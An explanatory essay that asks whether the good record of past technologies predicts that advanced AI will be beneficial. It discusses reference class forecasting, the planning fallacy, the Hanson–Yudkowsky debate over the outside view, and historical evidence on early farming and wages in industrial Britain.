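# Does the history of technology predict how advanced AI will turn out?

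## What is the argument from past technology?

The argument from past technology is the inference that advanced AI will probably be broadly beneficial because earlier technologies were. Advanced AI here means AI able to do most of the thinking that people now do in research, management and other work. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026, so a forecast of how it will turn out has to draw on something other than experience with it, and the history of technology is an obvious place to look. Steam power, vaccines, electricity, cars and computers all had their costs and their critics, and most of the world now lives longer and far more comfortably than it did before them. Many people take that history as good reason to expect the same of AI. They usually put the thought in a sentence or two. At full length it runs:

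1. Over the past few centuries new technologies, taken together, have made human life much better, despite the harm that some of them did.
2. Advanced AI will be a new technology.
3. What has held for past technologies will probably hold for a new one, unless the new one differs from them in some way that bears on the outcome.
4. Advanced AI does not differ from them in any such way.
5. Therefore advanced AI will probably make human life better.

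Hardly anyone disputes that AI is a technology, and economists and historians can test the claim about past centuries against data. Most of the disagreement is over whether AI differs from earlier technologies in a way that matters. People who use the argument in conversation tend to assume that it doesn't, without saying so.

### Two statements of it

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), wrote that "every new technology that matters" has set off a moral panic, and gave electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the Internet as examples. He grants that a panic does not prove there is nothing to fear, and that many new technologies led to bad outcomes, but says the same technologies were often "otherwise enormously beneficial to our welfare". He is appealing to two different records, one of false alarms, which bears on how far to trust people who raise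 alarms, and one of benefits, which bears on what AI itself will do.

History is only part of Andreessen's case. His shortest description of what AI could be, in the copy of the essay that Alan Jacobs annotated, is "A way to make everything we care about better". He bases this on social science research finding that more intelligent people tend to do better in health, income, learning and much else. This argument is about how AI would work and doesn't depend on the history of technology. But the research compares more intelligent people with less intelligent people, so it doesn't directly show that people would benefit from living alongside more intelligent machines.

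In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a more cautious version of the argument, "AI as Normal Technology", which groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) summarizes their view that the effects of AI will more likely "fit inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology". On his account, it is normal for a new technology to produce bubbles and monopolies, and to destroy some jobs while creating others. It is also normal for an industry to be dangerous until regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining were, and for attackers and defenders to race each other to a new balance "without destroying the world".

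### Three conclusions from one history

People use this history to argue that AI will be good on balance, that its effects will come slowly, or that it will not cause a catastrophe. Someone who calls AI a normal technology may mean any of these, yet each can be true while the others are false. Coal smoke changed the climate slowly, over two centuries, but still did harm. Penicillin went from a laboratory curiosity to mass production in a few years and did a great deal of good. Someone who sees a 90% chance of a splendid outcome from AI and a 10% chance of disaster thinks AI will probably be beneficial, but that risk is far too high by any ordinary standard of safety.

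Each conclusion also needs different evidence. One would need to add up gains and losses across many technologies to show that AI will be good on balance, and measure how long earlier inventions took to spread to show that its effects will be slow. Thompson observed in May 2026 that, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. That fits the slow view, though it concerns the AI of early 2026, not advanced AI. The historical record is least useful for judging the risk of catastrophe, because an outcome that might occur once in a great many cases would barely affect the averages.

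### The vocabulary of predicting from past cases

Forecasters have terms for this kind of reasoning, which a kitchen renovation can illustrate. Suppose a couple want to know whether their new kitchen will be ready on time, and they find twenty earlier renovations in houses like theirs. Those twenty are a *reference class*, a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to predict it. If fourteen of the twenty finished late, the *base rate* of lateness, meaning how often it occurred within the class, is 70%. The couple are doing reference class forecasting if they put their own chance of delay at 70% before looking at the details of their plans.

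They have then taken the *outside view*, a prediction from similar past cases. The *inside view* is a prediction from the workings of the case itself. To take it, the couple would ask when the tiles arrive, how many days the plumber needs and whether the electrician can start before the plumber leaves, and then add up the days. The inside view includes facts that an average leaves out, such as a plumber's broken arm, but it misses the delays that nobody plans for, which the outside view includes. If the couple reason only that their kitchen will take four months because the neighbours' did, they are using an *analogy*, a comparison with one or a few past cases, too few to give a base rate.

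The argument from past technology is an outside-view argument, with all technology as its reference class and a high base rate of benefit. A comparison of AI with electricity alone is an analogy. Andreessen's point about intelligence is an inside-view argument.

### A default or a verdict

Some people treat the argument as a starting point. They expect AI to be good, but evidence about AI in particular can change their minds. Others think the argument settles the question. They say every generation has wrongly thought its own machines were the exception, so there is no need to look closely at AI.

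Critics reply that this argument makes a bucket error, which means grouping distinct things under one concept and then reasoning as if they were the same. A plough, a hair clip, a computer virus and a device that tracks a diabetic's blood sugar are all technology, but they share only some application of knowledge about the world, which is too abstract to predict whether the next technology will help or hurt. The critics add that people who list technology's successes tend to omit weapons, although governments have banned or restricted chemical and nuclear weapons with little loss to the world. AI would fit the category "weapon" or "alien mind" about as well as it fits "technology", and each category would lead to a different forecast.

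Those who defend the default compare it to the rule that lying is wrong. The rule has exceptions, but it usually holds, so a person tempted to make an exception should want strong evidence first. They have not seen such evidence for AI, since they know of no good argument that ordinary business incentives would lead to catastrophe. Some of them still think the risk of catastrophe is far too high and support regulation and safety research. They object only to treating AI as an exception to the default.

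Forecasters don't have to use the broadest reference class just because advanced AI doesn't exist yet. A bolder defence of the argument is that rationality requires it, because nobody can examine an advanced AI to learn which narrower class it belongs in, and the broadest class contains the most cases. But extra cases improve an estimate only if they resemble the new one, and a reference class has to pass certain tests before anyone can assume they do. Forecasters can also learn something about AI by studying existing models and the firms that build them.

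The modest default survives in a weaker form. Past technologies are a mixed collection, but most turned out well, which gives some reason for optimism about the next one. However, a default this general should give way to fairly modest evidence about a particular technology, and its defenders ask for strong evidence. The closed version fails because, as Andreessen grants, many technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the fact that AI is a technology cannot by itself settle how it will turn out.

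### The main objection

The evidence about AI that critics cite most often concerns who was in charge of past technological change. All the technologies in the record are cases of *human-driven change*, in which people do most of the inventing, deciding and working. The steam age has examples of people in each of these roles.

- **Inventing.** In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, saw that the steam engines of his day wasted heat because they cooled the whole cylinder at every stroke, and he devised a separate chamber in which to condense the steam.
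- **Deciding.** Mill owners chose whether to buy engines and where to put them. Parliament chose what the owners might do with them, and in 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills.
- **Working.** Engines took over much of the heavy labour, but people dug the coal, fed the boilers, drove the locomotives and tended the looms.

Advanced AI, by definition, could do most of the thinking in all three roles. If past technologies had good results because people directed them, or because employers and governments needed people's work, then that history is weaker evidence about a world without those conditions. Thompson describes a related worry. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas AI systems that write their own code could build better systems, which could build better ones in turn.

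The objection is a reason to trust the historical record less, but not a reason to expect disaster. Anyone who expects disaster has to argue for it from how AI works. The objection also applies in degrees, because decisions could pass to machines gradually. A chief executive who follows an AI adviser on every large question still signs the papers, so this could happen without any formal change or a clear date on which human-driven change ended.

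### How far AI had taken over by December 2026

By December 2026 AI had taken over part of the inventing, much of some kinds of work and, as far as anyone had measured, rather little of the deciding. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found working with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct a day later. The usual measure of how much work AI can do is the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time.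 Kwa and colleagues (2025), of the testing organisation METR, put it at around 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 320 minutes on the revised set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure. Judgement lagged behind, though. When METR asked models to design tests of AI for its researchers, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

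The trend in time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Ordinary work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

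The kind of invention that matters most to the objection is the invention of better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR relied on most heavily in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, based on what it had seen by late September, that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers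 than with the best human researchers and no AI.

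## When does a reference class support a forecast?

The argument from past technology places advanced AI in the class of technologies, most of which turned out well. But any event belongs to many classes, and these often have different base rates. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the *reference class problem*. The English logician John Venn described it in 1866, and the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach discussed it in the twentieth century.

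Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo that a thousand people attend but only ten pay for. Ten attendees are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he got in without paying could be put at 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is compared with the whole crowd, the scouts or the Canadians.

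A narrower class seems preferable because it uses more of what the forecaster knows about Alfred. That rules out the whole crowd, which contains both smaller groups. It doesn't settle the choice between the scouts and the Canadians, since neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only person in both. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Where two such classes overlap, he thought there was no formal solution and the forecaster had to find out more about the overlap.

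Arithmetic is enough to show whether Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, but only ten people paid, so one payer must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person who does, so he paid. This answer depends on how the groups overlap, and nobody could have reached it by choosing among the three percentages.

Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too*, that the problem arises in some form under every major account of probability that gives forecasters real guidance, not only under those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which evidence should determine the belief. Hájek proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, there is one probability that Alfred paid given that he was a scout, and another given that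 he is Canadian. Similarly, the probability that AI turns out well given only that it is a technology could be high, but a forecaster who knows more about AI might still have no reason to use that probability as a forecast.

Insurers and hospitals face the same difficulty and manage it because they make many predictions. Suppose two computer models predict which patients will be back in hospital within twelve weeks, and for the same 500 patients, one model gives each a 20% chance and the other 60%. If about 100 return, the 60% model was wrong about this group and its designers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that two models cannot keep disagreeing widely about a large share of cases while both fit the data, because the disputed cases are themselves a reference class on which to test the models. This method fails for a single patient, because either outcome is compatible with both forecasts,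 and the arrival of advanced AI is much more like that single case.

### Where the method has worked

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. About a year in, each member wrote down how long they thought the rest would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the story from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), which argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as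 unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

That is one story, and the expert was relying on memory. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, collected better evidence by asking 37 Canadian students when they would hand in their honours theses. The average best guess was 33.9 days away, but those who finished took an average of 55.5 days. Fewer than a third met their own estimate. Even when the students assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, their average guess was 48.6 days. Still, these inside-view estimates were informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

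In a later experiment, Buehler and his colleagues gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some students only predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar work. A third group recalled this and also described how the new exercise might follow the same pattern.

| Before predicting, students | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in days |
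|---|---|---|---|
| had no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| recalled them and connected them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past made no difference until the students connected it to the task. Doing so removed the optimism, but individual predictions were still about as far off as before, and were now as likely to be too late as too early. The students also said that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. If they had simply predicted the same again, they would have been much too pessimistic, since on average they took 4.3 days when they had a week and 9.1 when they had two. So even a familiar and apparently suitable reference class, short assignments with deadlines, would have given the wrong answer if applied mechanically.

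Other studies of everyday tasks mostly favour the outside view. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) tested reference class forecasting on personal projects in four studies with 1,425 participants. The method made predictions less optimistic in three of the studies. In two earlier studies, Friesdorf had found that people who knew they tended to finish late still made equally optimistic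 predictions.

The largest body of data is on construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and his colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of transport projects in twenty countries over seventy years. *(Behaviour Science) #21 Planning Fallacy* (2026) gives the average overruns as 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. A ministry with an estimate of £100 million for a new railway can start from £145 million and ask whether anything about this line justifies a lower figure. The adjustment helps even if, as Flyvbjerg believes, some promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved.

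Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, tested whether people could learn such habits. From 2011 to 2015, his team competed in tournaments run by an American intelligence research agency, in which volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics. Some volunteers, chosen at random, took a tutorial of under an hour that taught them to begin with a reference class. In 2016 Welton Chang, Eva Chen, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock reported that the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens. The tutorial also taught people to update on news and learn from past errors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using reference classes.

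The people who developed the method meant forecasters to consider the details of the case at hand as well. Collins's *The outside view* quotes instructions that Dan Lovallo and Kahneman wrote for executives in 2003. The planner selects a class of past projects, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and uses details of the new project to place it at an appropriate point in that distribution. Lovallo and Kahneman wrote that choosing the class "involves both art and science". Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* cites similar advice from the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged planners to use reference classes in addition to traditional methods.

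### Does "all technologies" qualify?

Yudkowsky's 2010 essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* compares the student studies to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has drawn many balls can roughly predict the next one without knowing how the barrel was filled. The comparison works when there are many past cases, they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble one another, and the same process produced all of them. Theses and railways meet these conditions fairly well. Political events meet them less well, though Tetlock's forecasters could at least check their answers within months and see whether a comparison class had helped.

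Past technologies would make a large reference class, but nobody has recorded their outcomes. A ministry can look up each railway's planned and actual cost. No similar list gives the net benefit of each technology, and it's hard to see what anyone would enter for the car or for nuclear fission. People instead judge from the examples they remember, and enthusiasts remember different ones from critics.

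Past technologies differ enormously in cost, speed, danger and purpose, so being unusual in any of these ways doesn't by itself exclude AI from the reference class. But the class can't show the effect of changing a feature that all past cases shared. People directed every past technology, so the record shows how often technology turns out well under human direction and contains no cases without it.

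Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 90% of past technologies were beneficial, and let *p* be the probability that people stay in charge of advanced AI. Let *q* be the probability that things go well if they don't. The probability of a good outcome is then

0.9 × *p* + *q* × (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 1, the historical figure of 90% carries over unchanged. If *p* is one half, the answer lies anywhere between 45% and 95%, depending on *q*, which can't be estimated from the historical record. A defender of the argument can reply that every important technology had some feature for the first time, and the record stayed good regardless. This is a fair objection to dismissing the record for novelty alone. To answer it, a critic has to explain why human direction affected the outcomes when so many other features did not, which requires drawing on causes as well as frequencies.

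It is also uncertain whether the same process will produce advanced AI. Companies build today's models for paying customers, with oversight from investors, courts and regulators, much as they built cars and computers. In this respect, near-term AI fits the class reasonably well. But a base rate can stop applying when the process behind it changes. If railway promoters learned that the ministry always adds 45% to their estimates, they might lower those estimates further, and 45% would no longer be enough. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, an August 2025 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, similarly argues that past rates of individual career achievement stop applying once a model can draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. Advanced AI could change the process more deeply, because it might do the research and management that produce later technologies.

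### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

People were arguing about whether AI has a usable reference class long before language models existed. In October 2005, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed Kahneman and Lovallo's idea of the outside view on a mailing list for futurists. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning that the cases don't influence one another and all come from the same source. He saw no such data for AI and concluded that there was no outside view of when it would arrive.

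Hanson proposed a reference class of events that someone had predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. He suggested collecting such predictions and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson knew roughly how the count would turn out before he defined the class. He asked why the class shouldn't be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. No list of such predictions existed, either, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the cases that suited their thesis. The curriculum team, by contrast, had an obvious comparison and an expert who already knew the results.

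Later that day, Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such strict condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful statistics. Hanson wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is ...", just as simple linear formulas often beat expert intuition. He was right about what the paper requires. But the outside view earned its reputation mostly on tasks where similar cases were easy to find and outcomes were easy to check. Those successes do not show how much of the advantage remains as the comparison gets cruder.

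In 2010 a LessWrong member who wrote as "taw" applied the outside view to AI. Many people on the forum expected a "singularity", by which Yudkowsky meant an explosion of machine intelligence. Taw classed this expectation with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%. Some readers replied that expecting the future to be just like the past has an equally poor record.

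The 0% figure also depends on who classifies the predictions. Someone who predicted in 1700 that most people in rich countries would one day give up farming would have been right, but people could disagree about whether that counts as a new world. A hundred failures also don't make a success impossible in the next case. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 in 102, or about 1%. Evidence that is fifty times more likely if the new prediction is true than if it is false would raise that to about 33%. A base rate like taw's is a reason to ask for strong evidence, but such evidence can exist.

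Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Taw had proposed failed prophecies as the reference class for AI. Hanson had proposed the beginnings of farming and industry, after which the economy grew much faster. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, which suggest that people who expect things to carry on as before will look absurdly cautious. Each comparison implies a different future, so whatever happens, someone will be able to say that they chose the right precedent. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept predictions that were weak and vague. He objected above all to people who cited a reference class as a reason to stop considering arguments. The student data might justify stopping, but he didn't think three or four episodes of economic growth could.

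In the comments, Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and the growth comparison was only one of his contributions. He described the inside and outside views as a continuum and said the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. In his account, an outside view relies on surface features that many people have found useful, while an inside view relies on concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions but maintained that he had done so in the quoted post. Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without labels and asking how much they reveal about AI, and he thought that farming, described this way, revealed little. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky wanted to reason from "intelligence" and "self-improving",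 he should say what those words leave out and look at how well others had done with them.

Hanson's test is the more demanding of the two, and it applies to both men. "Technology" is a familiar category, but it is too broad to have a clear record of predicting whether the next technology will be beneficial. "Self-improving AI" is more specific, and in 2010 it had no record at all. Both sides had examples of long-range success. Since 1800, people have repeatedly predicted, often with detailed evidence, that shortages of coal, food or oil would halt economic growth, and anyone who ignored the details and assumed that growth would continue did better. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear weapons by thinking about chain reactions, when no past weapon gave any hint of them. Either side's examples could be selective. To find out which method does better, someone would have to collect old forecasts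 of both kinds and score them all, including the forgotten ones.

### What people mean by "outside view"

By 2021, the phrase "outside view" was so widely used in discussions of AI that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using it. His essay *Taboo "Outside View"* lists things he had heard people call the outside view, including reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to expert surveys and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He lists one well-known model of AI timelines under both the outside view and the inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. He worried that people were using the phrase to give their hunches the credibility that reference class forecasting had earned in experiments. He also asked people to say so when they were using an analogy.

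Kokotajlo opens with someone's remark that forecasters must use the outside view because nobody has seen advanced AI take off. He thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many take-offs to study. His reply also works against the bolder defence of the argument from past technology, since a lack of close precedents doesn't make distant ones more informative.

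A reviewer on the forum agreed with much of the essay but thought its main recommendation too absolute. The reviewer said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their judgements, and that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but no one wants to retire those words. The reviewer suggested instead that speakers say which method they mean, and that listeners ask. Kokotajlo called this sensible but stood by the original recommendation. Another reader still used the terms to distinguish broadly between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms, without assuming that science favours looking at patterns.

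The milder rule is enough here. When someone says that on the outside view AI will be fine, a listener can ask which reference class they are using, how many cases it contains and how those cases turned out. Sometimes the speaker will know. If the speaker answers instead that predictions of doom sound silly, the experiments on theses and Christmas shopping don't support the forecast.

### "But AI is Different"

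Most of these writers were criticising careless claims that AI resembles something in the past, but *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay that an AI policy blogger published for an unnamed friend, criticises careless claims that it doesn't. The author describes a pattern in arguments about the dangers of AI. When sceptics say that societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When they point out that humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, the reply is that a clever enough system would find ways to do so. When they cite evidence of bottlenecks in AI research, the reply is that a future system would get around them. The author complains that the premise of a sufficiently powerful machine "cannot lose", because people can use it to dismiss any base rate.

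According to the essay, this premise accounts for much of the gap between well-informed people who put the risk at 1% and those who put it at 50%. The essay adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output. Predicting an unprecedented system from first principles should be harder than explaining these past events.

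This is a good objection to people who never say what the difference is or what would count against it. It is weaker against a specific claim with observable consequences, such as the claim that AI could take over the work of improving AI. Some of those consequences have begun to appear. The essay says that current systems show no recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but METR has estimated that progress at Anthropic sped up, and guessed that AI was the main reason. People were still directing the research, so this falls well short of a self-improving machine. Still, a long period with no speed-up would have counted against the claim.

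Luci, a commenter that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent, replied to the essay that if nobody can confidently predict an unprecedented system, then nobody can be confident that it belongs with coerced populations or past technology panics either. Anyone who classes AI with other technologies is claiming that it resembles them in the ways that matter, and this claim needs as much support as the claim that it differs. Luci concluded that the reasonable position is wide uncertainty, which calls for caution because the worst outcomes are so bad. Luci is right that both claims need equal support, so the argument from past technology can't assume similarity by default. But the case for caution needs further argument, since delay would also do harm, including by postponing any medical treatments that advanced AI would bring. Evidence about why past technologies turned out well can also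 narrow the initial uncertainty by favouring one side.

Another commenter proposed using history for some questions and conceptual analysis for others. On this view, past technologies can help predict how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but they are a poor guide to whether it will eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. Electricity, television and the internet never did all of that work, but there was no clear way they could have.

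## Has technological change been good for people?

The argument from past technology starts from the claim that new technologies, taken together, have made human life much better. ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, makes a strong version of this claim in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), where it treats it as a fact that two centuries of major inventions did not bring "widespread job losses, societal instability, or diminished human worth". The data support a weaker claim. People today are far healthier and richer than in 1800, but the generations who lived through the largest changes often gained little, and some of them lost.

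### The gains since 1800

Life expectancy is the number of years a newborn would live if death rates stayed as they were in the year of its birth. Around 1800 the world average was under 30 and no country's was clearly above 40, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long* (2018). Estimates for individual countries that far back are rough. By 2019 the world average was 72.6 years, slightly higher than in Norway in 1950, then the healthiest country in the world.

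Most of this gain came after 1900. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the world average at 32 years in 1900 and 73 in 2023, a gain of about 41 years. The average rose by only a few years over the century before 1900, when steam engines, railways and telegraphs spread. Deaths in childhood also fell sharply. For most of human history around half of all newborns died before the age of 15, and Our World in Data's *Child and Infant Mortality* gives figures of about a quarter for 1950 and 4% for 2020.

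Extreme poverty is harder to measure over two centuries, because prices and diets have changed so much. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimated in 2021 that about three-quarters of the world's people could not afford basic necessities in 1820, and that about a tenth could not in 2018. The world had roughly 1 billion people in 1820 and 7.6 billion in 2018, so around 750 million people were extremely poor in each year. The number who were not extremely poor rose from about 250 million to almost 7 billion.

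Technology also improved for thousands of years before 1800, but people benefited far less. *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, an essay about teaching economic history, argues that a typical person in 1500, or even in 1875, was not much better off materially than one in 3000 BC. It attributes this to population growth, patriarchy and predation by elites, which used up the gains from better tools and crops. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed grants for a large foundation, reached a similar view in his 2021 essay series *Has Life Gotten Better?* He found that life had improved greatly over the last two centuries or so, but he found little clear evidence of improvement over the several thousand years before that. The favourable base rate therefore comes from a short, recent period, and someone in 1700 could reasonably have concluded that new technology usually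 did little for ordinary people.

### Early farming

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East, and people elsewhere later adopted it or invented it independently. Early farmers left no records of wages or deaths, so researchers study their bones. Adult height depends partly on diet and illness in childhood. Earlier studies found that the first farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter on average than the hunter-gatherers before them. This difference suggests a serious decline in health, but farmers often migrated into a region from elsewhere and might have been shorter because of their genes.

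Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*. They estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their long bones, and used DNA from the same people to predict how tall each should have been compared with the others. Relative to this prediction, farmers of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were 3.82 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. On the same measure, people then grew taller through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages, ending 3.27 cm above the Neolithic farmers.

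The result is fragile. The sample includes only 23 hunter-gatherers, and the genetic score accounts for just 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's general ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm and could easily have been due to chance. They think this adjustment counts part of the genetic effect twice, but they still advise caution. Damage to teeth and skulls, which can result from illness or hunger in childhood, was still common in the Bronze Age, when heights had already recovered. Of the skeletons complete enough to check, 14 out of 18 from the Neolithic and 12 out of 13 from the Bronze Age had at least one mark of such damage.

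Larger collections of skeletons show how much the effect varied by region. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) measured the skeletons of 407 people from Central and Southeast Europe, dating from about 7100 BC to AD 850. The early farmers were smaller than the foragers before them and the farmers after them, and body size took some 6,000 years to recover. However, the foragers came from two unusual settlements on the Danube with plenty of fish, so they may have been better fed than most foragers.

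*Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) draws on 3,507 skeletons from seven regions. In some regions, people began getting smaller before they took up farming. Body size stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated local plants and kept hunting and gathering for a long time. In Central and Northern Europe, people became taller around the time natural selection spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood.

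Still, a decline in height was common. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 separate analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Smaller bodies may not reflect hunger and disease alone, though. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had children closer together and grew in number. Their bodies may have used energy for reproduction and fighting infection instead of growth.

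Farming probably made childhood harder in much of Europe and in many other places for thousands of years. After allowing for genes, the loss in height is only a few centimetres. We can't tell from skeletons whether people preferred hunting to farming.

### Industrial Britain

Britain's industrial revolution, from about 1760 to 1840, left much better records, and historians have argued about them ever since. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) reports that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

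Allen thinks the pause in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked. New machinery made capital more valuable, so profits rose, and factory owners reinvested much of them. Around the middle of the century, the stock of capital caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise along with output. On this account, the investment benefited the grandchildren of the workers who had gone without in 1820.

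*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) repeated the comparison with newer estimates of national output. Between 1770 and 1820, a period of famous inventions, output per worker rose only 16% and real wages rose 12%. By 1840 they were 44% and 27% above their 1770 levels. Wages did lag behind output, but by less than Allen had found, and for most of the period there was little growth to share. The population was also growing about twice as fast as the earlier economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts calculates that before industrialisation the extra people would have cut wages by about 25%, so even a small rise was good by past standards.

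The two economists disagree most about who received the gains. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860. Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%, and that profits grew at the expense of landowners. The difference arises largely from which prices wages are compared with. Labour's share should be calculated using the prices of what the country produced, which newer output data allowed Crafts to do. This matters because British cotton cloth was becoming cheaper much faster than the food and rent that workers paid for. Other historians find that real wages grew by 35% or even 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but neither Allen nor Crafts finds the more optimistic wage series convincing.

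Averages also hide workers who did very badly, which nobody in the debate disputes. Handloom weavers' pay fell from 276 pence a week in 1805 to 75 pence by 1830, as power looms took over their trade.

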